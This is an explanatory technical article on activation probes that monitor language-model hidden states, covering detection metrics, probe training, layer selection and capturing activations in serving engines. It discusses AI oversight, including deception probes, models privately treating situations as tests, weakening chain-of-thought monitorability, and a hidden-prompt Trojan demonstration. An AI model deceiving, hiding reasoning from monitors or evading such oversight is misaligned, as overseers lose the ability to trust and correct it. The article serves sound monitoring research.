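# Monitoring the Hidden States of Generative Models Without Changing Their Outputs

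## Hidden states, outputs and what it means to watch without interfering

A generative model produces text, images or actions by computing many intermediate results that users never see. These results are the model's hidden states. They are numbers in a computer's memory, so whoever runs the model can copy them while it works and use them to estimate, for example, whether the reply is heading towards instructions for a weapon or whether the next statement is false. A program that does this without changing the output is a sensor. Researchers first wrote such programs to study neural networks, but by October 2026 sensors were in daily use. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists "activation probes", a simple kind of sensor, as the lowest layer of the company's internal monitoring.

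### From prompt to text

Most of the research deals with language models built on the transformer, the neural network design behind today's chatbots. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. It stores a table with one vector, or list of numbers, for each token. In the 7-billion-parameter version, each vector is 4,096 numbers long. The software splits a prompt into tokens and looks up each one's vector in the table.

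Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in this case. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes something from it and adds the result, so that each token position carries a running sum, the residual stream. Two components contribute to the sum. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network works on each position by itself. For position $t$ and layer $\ell$:

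$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + a_t^{(\ell)} + m_t^{(\ell)}$$

Here $a$ is what attention adds, $m$ is what the feed-forward network adds, and $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state, which many papers call the activation. The small Llama 2 has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each, or 131,072 numbers for every token. In these models, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so its hidden states don't change when later tokens arrive.

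After the final layer, the model converts the last hidden state into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software then either picks the most likely token every time (greedy selection) or draws one at random according to the probabilities. In random drawing, a starting number called the seed determines the whole sequence of draws. The software appends the chosen token to the text, and the process repeats for the next token.

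Generation has two phases. The model first processes all the prompt's tokens together and stores some of the results for attention to use later. It then produces one new token per pass. Hidden states exist in both phases, so a sensor can return a reading on the prompt before the model generates the first word of the reply. *Chaos in reason* (2026), which treats language models as dynamical systems, calls a trajectory of hidden states horizontal if it stays at one layer and follows the newest token from step to step, and vertical if it follows a single token up through the layers. A sensor that tracks how a reply develops follows a horizontal trajectory.

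### Observing, stopping and steering

Write $h_t$ for all the hidden states at position $t$, across every layer. A sensor is then any function

$$s_t = g(h_1, \ldots, h_t)$$

whose result has no path back into the model. The function can be a weighted sum of a few thousand numbers or a second neural network. What matters is the missing path. The next token depends on the tokens so far, the weights and the current random draw, and $s_t$ is none of these. With the same prompt and seed, the first generated token is therefore the same with or without the sensor. The second step then starts from identical text and gives an identical token, and so on to the end of the reply.

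This argument is mathematical, and its conclusion may not hold in software. The sensor's code might overwrite the memory it was supposed to read, or use up a random number that the sampler needed. Even when the code is correct, rounding on real hardware can differ between two runs, so engineers have to test that the outputs match rather than assume it. A sensor may also delay the reply without changing its words.

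People often use "monitoring" to describe methods that do interfere with the output. The most common is stopping, where a rule ends the generation once $s_t$ crosses a threshold. The tokens up to that point are the same ones the model would have written without the rule, but the rest are never generated. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes blocking an agent's actions before they cause harm as a core approach to oversight. (An agent is a model that acts through tools, for instance by running code.) A block usually changes more for an agent than for a chatbot, because the agent gets some kind of error message and continues from there, down a path it would not otherwise have taken.

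Steering goes further and edits the hidden states themselves. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of preliminary notes, describes an example in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. The researchers gave the model 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They traced the drop to an internal feature associated with refusal, which kept attention away from the correct answer. Steering the hidden states against that one feature raised accuracy to 93%.

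Reading and steering are easily confused because the same vector can be used for both. The dot product of a hidden state and a "refusal" direction gives a reading without altering the state. Adding that direction to the hidden state changes what the model writes. Researchers need such edits to test whether a direction influences behaviour, but an edited run no longer shows what the model would have done otherwise.

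A sensor that only observes hidden states leaves the model's outputs unchanged, but this guarantee does not cover how its readings are used. In OpenAI's system, the probes sit below a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further layer of automated investigation and human responders, and the system is meant to let people intervene. A developer who used sensor readings as a reward in training would also change the model's later outputs by changing its weights.

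### Measuring how well a sensor detects

A sensor usually gives a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it sets off an alarm. Suppose a sensor gives three harmful replies scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four harmless replies scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, the alarm catches two of the three harmful replies, a true positive rate of 67%, and goes off for one of the four harmless ones, a false positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm and still catches the same two harmful replies.

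The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, so calculating it doesn't require choosing a threshold. The example has 3 × 4 = 12 such pairs, and the harmful reply scores higher in 11 of them, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Because the AUROC averages over all thresholds, a detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many harmful cases at the very low false positive rate that a busy service needs.

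AUROC does not measure calibration. A sensor is calibrated if its scores work as probabilities, so about 80 of every 100 replies that score 0.8 should turn out to be harmful. If only 40 do, the sensor is overconfident. Halving every score in the example would turn a 0.8 into a 0.4 but leave the AUROC at 11/12, because the order stays the same. Calibration matters a good deal to someone who reads the score as a risk, but little to someone who only wants to rank cases for review.

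### If the states follow from the text, why read them?

One objection to monitoring hidden states is that a sensor cannot provide any information about a reply that the text and the weights lack. Hidden states follow from the weights and the tokens, so anyone who has both can compute every hidden state afterwards. Formally, for a fixed model, if the hidden states $h$ are a function of the text $x$, then $I(Y;h) \le I(Y;x)$ for any label $Y$, where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

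Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, worked out when the premise holds. They used the idea of observability from control engineering, where a system is observable if its outputs determine its internal state. The "feelings" of the title are a half-serious name for internal trajectories that the output does not reveal. In their formal description, a language model has a window of $c$ tokens. At each step it maps the window to a vector and turns the vector into a token. The new token then enters the window and the oldest drops out.

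Their first theorem follows almost immediately. After $t$ steps, the observer has seen the last $t$ tokens in the window, and after $c$ steps, the whole window. An observer who also knows the prompt knows the full window at every step, so exactly one trajectory of internal states is compatible with the visible text. The theorem assumes that the model picks its tokens deterministically, but the argument largely holds for random sampling too, because the observer can see each sampled token in the output.

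Two design changes can prevent a model's output from determining its hidden state. One is to feed a vector of real numbers back into the model instead of a token. Liu and colleagues prove that this is true of some models with this design, but they do not show that it is true of all of them. The other change, which is far more common, is to add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the provider places before the user's text and that the user cannot see. Several internal trajectories can then produce the same words.

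Liu and colleagues tested how often different hidden prompts produce identical text by running GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 100 single-token hidden prompts and greedy selection. Even after 100 generated tokens, the largest group of hidden prompts that produced identical text made up about 35% of the total for GPT-2 and 20% for Llama 2. When the hidden prompt was an average of ten token vectors, the figures were 70% and 15%. In a third design, the hidden slot held a blend of the model's own top candidates from the previous step, and the observer knew everything except how many candidates were blended. The largest group then reached about 80% for GPT-2 and 30% for Llama 2. A well-chosen user prompt can reveal many of these hidden differences. One that the researchers optimized to make GPT-2's replies diverge cut the largest group to 1%, which is still more than a single trajectory.

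To demonstrate a Trojan horse, researchers asked Llama 2 whether large language models are dangerous, once under an innocent hidden prompt and once under a malicious one. Both answers began with the same harmless definition, but the answer under the malicious prompt went on to direct the user to a link. The model's internal states differed even while the two texts were identical. Finding hidden prompts like this took less than ten minutes on old consumer graphics cards.

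Tests with one-token prompts on two old models are weak evidence about a commercial service. A stray word at the front of a conversation often has no effect, and a system prompt of several pages would presumably leave more traces in the replies. The logical point still holds, though, and the later conference version, *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* (2025), keeps it. The visible text is consistent with only one trajectory of internal states if it includes every token, but possibly with many if some tokens are hidden. Chatbot users do not see the system prompt, so the text they see may not determine the internal states. The company that runs the model has the weights and every token, so for the company the objection's premise is true.

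Even if a text determines the hidden states behind it, the company may still need to monitor those states, because they can be hard to recover from the text alone. Similarly, the product of two large primes determines both factors, but finding them is hard. The straightforward way to recover the hidden states is a replay, which means running the model over the text again. A replay still involves reading hidden states, only later and with an extra run. That may be sensible for an investigation after an incident, but it is too late if the alarm has to sound before the sentence is finished.

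The alternative is to have a person or another model judge the text, but the judge then has to reconstruct whatever the first model worked out internally. If a prompt asks for the currency of the country whose capital is Lima, the answer is the sol, and "Peru" appears nowhere in the text. If the model got there in two steps, its hidden states probably contained some trace of Peru, which a small classifier might detect. A human reader can fill in this gap at once, but filling in the gaps in a long proof, or in a plan to get around a security restriction, takes a lot of work, and the reader may get them wrong. Only measurement can show how much a sensor gains over a good reader of the text, or over a confidence score computed from the finished answer.

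### Why developers want it now

The basic technique dates from around 2016, when Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained simple linear classifiers, which they called probes, on individual layers of image-recognition networks to see how easily the correct label could be predicted from each layer. In the same year, Yossi Adi and colleagues used small classifiers to check whether vectors representing whole sentences preserved the sentences' length and word order. Both groups wanted to understand networks rather than protect a product.

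For a while developers had the easier option of monitoring the long chain of thought that reasoning models write out before they answer, which a monitor can read like any other text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and safety groups, recommended investing in chain-of-thought monitoring but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and might prove fragile.

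Seventeen months later, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* why Anthropic's interpretability researchers had turned towards monitoring. They are concerned that models now do more of their reasoning internally, without writing it in the chain of thought. Lindsey cites findings that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The first finding concerns ability, and a model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning when the stakes are high. The second is more relevant to whether someone reading the chain of thought would notice something wrong.

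UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published a day before Lindsey's post, defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from "its actions, outputs, and other available evidence". Hidden states belong to the "other available evidence". The institute warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful techniques could degrade. Taylor and colleagues track the properties that monitoring depends on when AISI tests models before release, and they found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI is worried about oversight in general, and it is Lindsey who concludes that monitors of internal activations have become urgent.

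There is some direct evidence that hidden states contain information missing from the output text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the hidden state from the description. When they applied this method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, some descriptions indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test, although its text never mentioned one. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked these cases with independent methods. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a different technique that identifies the concepts a model is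 poised to put into words. They also found internal reasoning that was absent from the output.

Both studies come from Anthropic, and neither method is an obvious choice for monitoring every token of a busy service. Writing a description in words requires a second language model. A linear probe on the small Llama 2 needs only 4,096 multiplications per token, but someone has to decide beforehand what it should detect.

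## Choosing what to detect, and where and when to read

Training a probe requires labelled examples, and the labels need a precise meaning. Suppose a law firm uses a legal-research assistant that sometimes invents citations. A lawyer asks it whether a landlord may keep a tenant's deposit, and it writes a two-page memo citing six cases, one of which, *Harlow v. Brandt*, does not exist. The firm wants a sensor that would have caught the invented case, so it has to decide what the sensor should detect, which tokens it should read, and at which layer.

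### Defining the target

Four common targets are easily confused, and each needs its own kind of label. "The model is wrong" describes a finished reply, so it takes one label per reply. "The model will probably be wrong on this prompt" describes a prompt before any reply exists. The same prompt can lead to a sound memo on one run and an invented case on the next, so the natural label is the share of sampled replies that contain an error. "This citation is invented" describes the few tokens that spell *Harlow v. Brandt*, so the labels must mark those tokens and not the five real cases. "The request is dangerous", perhaps because the user wants help forging a court order, describes only the prompt, so the label is the same whichever model answers.

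A memo can cite an invented case and still reach the right conclusion, or it can cite six real cases and misstate what one of them decided. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built something close to the sensor the law firm wants. Their labels cover invented names, dates and citations. They acknowledge that many factual errors are false relations between real things, so there is no invented entity to label.

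Targets that sound similar can differ a lot. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes probes that predict two kinds of difficulty from the same hidden states, before generation. Their rank correlation was 0.83 to 0.87 for how hard people find a question, but only 0.40 to 0.64 for how often the model itself succeeds. If the firm labelled prompts by how hard its lawyers find them, the resulting sensor might predict that difficulty accurately but be a poor guide to the assistant's own mistakes.

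"Lying" is an even vaguer term. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested published truth and lie probes on Llama 3.3 70B's answers to factual questions. In the first test, the true answers all came from a plain assistant prompt, and the false ones came from a prompt to play a character such as a flat-earther. Most probes scored an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94, but a probe could score well by recognising the prompt. When true and false answers shared the same character prompt, one probe fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and another from 0.90 to 0.33.

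The researchers then wrote questions where the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. All but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39, worse than guessing, which suggests that they were largely detecting whether an answer followed instructions. Better labels fixed much of this problem. A new probe, trained on data that included cases where following the instructions meant giving a false answer, scored 0.98 under the shared character prompt.

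### Where labels come from

Some targets can be checked automatically. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, labelled programs by running their unit tests. Legal citations are almost as easy to check, since a clerk can look up each case in a database, but labelling thousands of memos by hand is slow.

Obeso and colleagues automated the lookup. They collected prompts that call for many specific facts, including legal prompts based on landmark court cases, and let the target model answer. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then picked out each entity and labelled it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted both of the last two as hallucinated. A human checker agreed with the labels on 84% of 50 entities. In another test, on passages with planted errors, the system caught 729 of 904 errors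 and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Counting "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated would be risky for the law firm, because a web search may miss a real but obscure county ruling, and a probe trained on such labels could learn to flag rulings for being obscure.

A judging model can also compare an output with a reference answer. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o this way because simple string matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes running a critic model over the same output several times to make its token labels less noisy.

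When real examples are scarce, developers ask a language model to write them. The best synthetic examples come in pairs that differ only in the target, such as the same memo with a real citation and with an invented one. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) likewise gives each prompt both a harmful and a harmless reply in most of its tests for harmful replies, so a probe that recognises only the topic scores at chance.

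The drawback of such pairs is that the monitored model usually didn't write them. Its hidden states depend only on the tokens, whoever wrote them, but its own text consists mostly of tokens to which it assigned high probability, while a citation that someone else pasted in may contain unlikely ones. A probe trained on pasted citations could learn to detect unlikely tokens, and then miss citations that the model invents out of likely ones.

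For factual errors, it seems to matter little whether a probe is trained on the model's own text. When Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for Mistral-Small-24B on text from Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC was within 0.02 of that of a probe trained on Mistral's own text. *Grounding Probes* (2026) detects hallucinations from the hidden states of a separate observer model that only reads the text. Deception, unlike falsehood, depends on who wrote the text. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors scored 0.90 to 1.00 on deception that an instruction had prompted. On spontaneous deception, detectors trained on the model's own text scored 0.61 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.72 for a 70-billion-parameter one, while those trained on a fixed dataset scored 0.54 and 0.53. Instructing the legal assistant to make up cases would quickly produce positive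 examples, but the resulting sensor might not detect cases that the assistant makes up spontaneously.

### How many examples a probe needs

The firm may have thousands of sound memos and only a handful of confirmed inventions. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested this situation by detecting spam emails from the hidden states of Gemma-2-9b and dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B on MASK, a benchmark that first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. They kept only examples where the model knew the right answer. They compared balanced training sets with sets that combined a few positives with many negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty).

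With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. Recall at a 1% false positive rate rose by 0.093 on spam and 0.034 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUROC gain was close to zero. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini write more spam from the real examples. Doubling the positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse.

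The results don't fully support the word "reliable" in the title. The averages cover only the five best probe types, which a team with three positive examples could not easily identify in advance. When the researchers moved the spam probes from emails to text messages, the extra negatives changed AUROC by only 0.012 and lowered recall by 0.031. The researchers also note that spam is an easy concept for a modern model, and they read one layer per model. The result supports keeping all the negatives, but it doesn't show that three invented citations are enough to train a reliable probe.

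The number of examples a probe needs depends on how varied its target is. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations and measured how many were needed for half of the eventual improvement. The median was 22 for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, but 164 for whether a reply followed the user's instruction. Within any one kind of conversation, the figure was only 7 to 11 for all three targets. The medians differed because probes transferred between kinds of conversation better for some targets than for others. On real conversations, a probe trained on one kind scored an AUROC of 0.87 on the other kinds for high-stakes situations, 0.75 for harmful replies and 0.59 for following instructions. The law firm could run the same check by training a probe on invented cases and testing it on invented statutes and invented quotations. If the scores are poor, it needs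 training examples of each kind.

### Which token to read

A later reading usually draws on more evidence but leaves less time to act.

| Where the sensor reads | When the reading arrives | What the legal assistant can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | Before the first word | Search a case database first, or pass the question to a stronger model |
| Each generated token | Throughout the reply | Stop partway through a suspicious citation |
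| Tokens that carry the answer | As each citation is completed | Look up that citation before going on |
| End of the first sentence | Early in the reply | Start again at little cost |
| End of the answer | After the last word | Hold back the memo, if the user has not seen it yet |

Before generation begins, the hidden state of the last prompt token often contains a good deal of information about whether the model will succeed. Di Cicco gave 444 programming tasks to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and used a probe on that hidden state to predict whether the first attempt would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.88. Prompt length alone gave 0.66, and the probe still scored 0.84 after the linear effect of length was removed from the hidden states. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) found a similar signal in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.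 Probes trained on trivia questions also predicted success on other sets of factual questions.

Such a reading cannot distinguish between two replies to the same prompt, because the hidden state is identical for both. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, conclude that the training label should be a risk. The usual label comes from one greedy answer, which can mislead. Suppose the assistant gives the correct case 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% thinly over many wrong ones. If greedy selection picks the correct case, the label is "no error", although most sampled replies would be wrong. Miftakhova and Zaytsev instead sample $N$ answers and use the share that are incorrect:

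$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} Z_j$$

where $Z_j$ is 1 if answer $j$ is wrong and 0 otherwise. They prove that, among unbiased estimates of the error probability from these samples, this one has the least variance. They used $N = 10$, so a prompt with a true risk of 50% gets a label with a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

They tested these "soft targets" on five models and three question sets, using an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each prompt token. For Qwen2.5-7B on SQuAD, a short-answer reading-comprehension set, a linear probe on averaged hidden states had an AUROC of 0.59. The attention probe reached 0.77 with ordinary labels and 0.80 with soft targets, so most of the improvement came from the probe's design. Soft targets helped in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and question set and made no difference in the other two. All the models were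 small. The method also needs an automatic way to mark ten answers per prompt, which is harder for legal memos than for trivia.

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) inserts a few vectors into the model's input, trained to make errors easier to detect in the hidden states. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, PEP did better with readings taken before the answer than a linear probe did with readings taken after it. With readings taken after the answer, PEP raised the AUROC for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on trivia from 0.76 to 0.87. But the inserted vectors change the computation, so a monitor that must leave the reply unchanged has to run them in a separate pass. The probes also transferred badly, with an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.63 when trained on two datasets and tested on a third.

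**During and after the answer.** Waiting for the answer usually improves the reading. In all 12 of Bhatnagar and colleagues' comparisons, readings that included the answer had a higher AUROC than readings from the question alone, by 0.01 to 0.07. Waiting helps more on questions that take several steps. For Qwen2.5-7B, Miftakhova and Zaytsev's best AUROC rose from 0.80 before generation to 0.83 afterwards on SQuAD, and from 0.59 to 0.73 on HotpotQA, where questions combine facts from several sources. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reports that predictions of success from the prompt became steadily less accurate as GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model, reasoned for longer.

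A sensor can also read the hidden states after the model has generated part of its reasoning. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe used the hidden states from the first 48 generated tokens, in cases where the model had not yet stated an answer, to predict whether the eventual answer would be correct. It reached an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.64 for a simple word-count classifier given the same text. A fine-tuned language model did better than the word-count classifier on the text, and the probe did not outperform it.

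The tokens that state the answer are often the best place to read, but in free-form text they are hard to find without knowing the answer. Citations are easier to find because they follow a fixed format. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) describes a sensor for a similar problem, security reports that identify weaknesses by standard codes. The sensor averages the hidden states over the codes in the reply, excluding any copied from the prompt. Of 9,264 replies, 600 contained no suitable code, so the sensor gave no reading for them. The legal sensor would likewise skip cases that the lawyer had named in the question, and would give no reading for a memo without citations.

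The last token of the answer is a common choice because its hidden state can draw on everything before it. But models sometimes keep writing after they have answered the question. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) show Llama-3.1-8B answering "No" to a question about two film directors, then changing its answer to "yes" as it continues. Their rule, first-sentence truncation, has the probe read the last token of the first sentence instead. It raised the average AUROC of every detector they tried. They also report the silhouette score, which measures how well correct and incorrect answers form separate groups on a scale from −1 to 1. It rose from 0.006 to 0.101 on trivia questions but stayed at about zero on HotpotQA.

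The rule helped Llama more than Mistral-7B, which usually stopped after one sentence anyway, so its benefit seems to come mainly from removing padding. But these answers were limited to 30 tokens. In a two-page memo, the first sentence may contain no citation, so it would be better to read the legal sensor at each citation.

### Which layer to read

Developers usually choose a layer by running a sweep, in which they save the hidden states from every layer, train one probe per layer and compare the results. One pass of the model per example produces the hidden states for all the layers, so the main constraint is often storage. At two bytes per number, the small Llama 2 produces about 260 kilobytes of hidden states per token. Saving them for one token from each of 10,000 replies takes 2.6 gigabytes, but saving them for every token takes 1.3 terabytes if each reply is 500 tokens long.

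The best layer to read varies, but it is rarely the last one. For hallucinations, Mrykhin and Malykh found that the best layer was typically between the middle and the end of the network. For social bias, *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports that layer 1 or 2 was best in five of eight cases, probably because the evidence for bias was in individual words. Sometimes the choice hardly matters. In Di Cicco's model, the cross-validated AUROC varied only from 0.873 to 0.878 across the top eight layers.

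Picking the best layer from a sweep can exaggerate how well a sensor works. Suppose all 32 layers have a true AUROC of 0.80, and each measurement has an independent random error of about 0.02. The highest of the 32 measurements would then be about 0.84 on average. Neighbouring layers share much of their error, so the real effect is usually smaller. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) reports an effect of 0.001 to 0.019 in accuracy. But in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which tested models of brain recordings, choosing the layer on test data inflated the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. Bhatnagar and colleagues report the best layer for each setting in their main results, so those scores may be slightly too high.

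The remedy is to choose the layer without looking at the test data. Di Cicco split the tasks into training and test sets in 50 different ways, used cross-validation within each training set to pick the layer, and then tested the chosen probe once on the test set. The 0.88 reported above comes from this procedure. But it cannot make up for narrow training data. Von Klinski and colleagues found that choosing layers on held-out examples from each probe's own training set would have put two of their lie probes at layers 4 and 5 of an 80-layer model. They used a separate deception dataset to move these probes to layers 22 and 36.

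Wang and colleagues choose a layer without training a probe at each one. They instead estimate the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states at every layer, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the states vary. For each example, they divide the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest. The median ratio falls as the dimension rises, from 2 when the states lie along a line to about 1.07 in ten dimensions. The estimated dimension tends to peak in the middle layers and again near the output. The researchers suspect that the early peak reflects meaning and the late one reflects the wording of the next token, so they choose the earliest peak that is not immediately followed by another rise.

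On five question-answering datasets, the chosen layers gave Llama-3.1-8B an average AUROC of 0.7253, while choosing by the probe's validation loss gave 0.7250. For Mistral-7B, the scores were 0.853 and 0.846. The advantage was larger on summaries, where Mistral's scores were 0.77 and 0.71. With the hidden states already saved, the method took about 10 seconds for all 32 layers, while training the probes took 30. The method also needs no labels to pick a layer, which is more useful to a law firm building one sensor than saving 20 seconds, because the firm could keep its few confirmed inventions for training and testing the probe.

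## Copying hidden states out of a running model

Suppose the law firm has trained its citation probe and settled on layer 16. The vectors the probe needs stay in the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the assistant only briefly before the software reuses the space, so someone has to write code that copies them out in time.

Developers usually copy hidden states with a forward hook. Most open models are written in PyTorch, a programming library that lets developers attach a function, the hook, to any named part of a model, such as a layer. PyTorch runs the hook each time that part finishes and passes it the part's input and output. If the hook returns a value, that value replaces the part's output. This is one way to steer a model, but a sensor's hook should return nothing so that it leaves the output unchanged.

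When the assistant has just written the final token of *Harlow v. Brandt*, the model processes that token to choose the next one. Layer 16 leaves the updated residual stream in GPU memory as a vector of 4,096 numbers, which takes up 8 kilobytes. PyTorch then runs the hook, which copies the vector to new memory because later layers may overwrite the original. The hook sends the copy to the main processor (CPU), where the probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products. Layer 17 starts from the original vector, which the hook has not changed.

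*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that handles these steps. An operator writes a short file that names the layer, the tokens to read and the sensor that should receive their hidden states. The entry `prompt[-1]` selects the last prompt token, and `generated[*]` selects every generated token. On a serving engine, `generated[-1]`, the last generated token, never matches while a reply is in progress, because it isn't yet known which token will be last.

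### One batch, many users

Tools such as TransformerLens and NNsight are built for experiments in which the researcher chooses the texts, runs the model on them and knows which row of the result belongs to which text. *NNsight and NDIF* introduces a remote service that lets researchers share GPUs and large models, but they still run separate experiments.

A company with thousands of users runs its model on a fast serving engine, such as the open-source vLLM or SGLang. The UK's AI Security Institute timed its plug-in, *vLLM-Lens*, and other tools on 1,000 replies from a 30-billion-parameter model, saving one layer's hidden state at every token. The plug-in was about 8 times as fast as Hugging Face Transformers, the standard library for running open models, and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens. Its developers had tuned it on the cluster used for the comparison, and they expected a forthcoming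 version of NNsight to match it on a single GPU.

Serving engines get much of their speed from continuous batching. At each step, the engine takes a chunk of the prompt from some waiting requests and the most recently generated token from others. It stacks these tokens into a single table, with one row per token, and runs the table through the model in one pass. Requests join and leave constantly, so row 7 might hold part of one user's question in one step and part of another user's recipe in the next. The rows aren't labeled by request, so the hook has to work out which request each row belongs to.

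The engine's scheduler keeps the records needed for this. For each request, in row order, it notes the number of tokens $c$ that the model has already processed and the number $n$ that it will process in this step. Suppose the earlier requests in the batch take up $o$ rows. Then the request's tokens $i = 0, \ldots, n-1$ are at

$$\text{row} = o + i, \qquad \text{position} = c + i$$

Positions in the full sequence and within the reply both start at zero. If the prompt has $P$ tokens, a token at position $i \ge P$ in the full sequence belongs to the reply, and its position within the reply is $i - P$.

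For example, a batch might contain three requests. Request A has an 8-token prompt, of which the model has processed 4 tokens, and the scheduler has given it a chunk of 3. Request B has a 10-token prompt and 14 tokens processed, and request C has a 6-token prompt and 6 tokens processed. B and C each contribute one generated token.

| Row | Request | Calculation | Position | Kind of token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
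| 0 | A | 4 + 0 | 4 | Prompt |
| 1 | A | 4 + 1 | 5 | Prompt |
| 2 | A | 4 + 2 | 6 | Prompt |
| 3 | B | 14 + 0 | 14 | Generated, number 14 − 10 = 4 |
| 4 | C | 6 + 0 | 6 | Generated, number 6 − 6 = 0 |

A's last prompt token is at position 7, so it isn't in this batch. A sensor that took the last of A's rows would read position 6 as if the model had already processed the whole question.

In the next step, A processes its one remaining prompt token. B's reply has ended, and a new request, D, replaces it with a chunk of three tokens. Row 0 now holds A's position 7, rows 1 to 3 hold D's positions 0 to 2, and row 4 holds C's position 7. If the sensor kept the old mapping, in which row 3 belonged to B, it would add D's token in that row to its readings on B, and one client's question could set off an alarm on another client's memo.

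Undercurrent therefore rebuilds the mapping at every step and stops with an error if the batch contains an unrecognized request. *vLLM-Lens* maps rows to requests using the list of request names and the row boundaries, which are 0, 3, 4 and 5 in the first step above. It also discards the extra hidden states produced when the engine runs a few tokens past the end of a reply. Some batches contain rows that belong to no request. *CoRun* (2026) gives the example of an engine that pads 31 tokens to a batch of 32 with one dummy token.

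vLLM also has its own extraction feature, but the usage page, vLLM's *Extract hidden states*, presents it as a tool for offline analysis and for training other models. The page's example switches off the splitting of prompts into chunks.

### Capturing the wrong numbers

A hook that returns the wrong vectors is more dangerous than one that crashes, because the error is harder to notice. The wrong vectors can have the right length and plausible values, and a probe will compute a score from them just as it would from the correct ones.

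In vLLM's version of Llama, a hook that copies only the first vector a layer returns misses part of the residual stream. A layer's output should be the previous residual stream plus what attention and the feed-forward network add. For speed, vLLM postpones the last addition and merges it into the start of the next layer, so each layer returns the feed-forward result first and the running sum without it second. For example, with two numbers per vector, suppose the running sum is (3.0, −1.0), the feed-forward result is (0.2, 0.5) and the probe's weights are (1, 2). The full residual stream is (3.2, −0.5), which gives a reading of 2.2. The mistaken hook gives 1.2, a plausible value that doesn't reveal the error.

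Khatri's library adds the two vectors in separate memory. To check this, Khatri generated text with two tiny random models in both Hugging Face and vLLM and compared the captured vectors token by token. The vectors had to agree within one part in a thousand, while the mistake described here would make them differ by about their own size. The library passed on an Nvidia L4 GPU. Anyone who trains a probe with one program and deploys it in another needs this kind of test as well as a test that the model's output has not changed.

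A GPU carries out a model's forward pass as a long series of small programs called kernels, which the CPU normally launches one at a time. To avoid that work, engines record the series once as a CUDA graph and replay it with a single command. The hook is Python code that runs on the CPU, so it runs during the recording but not during replays.

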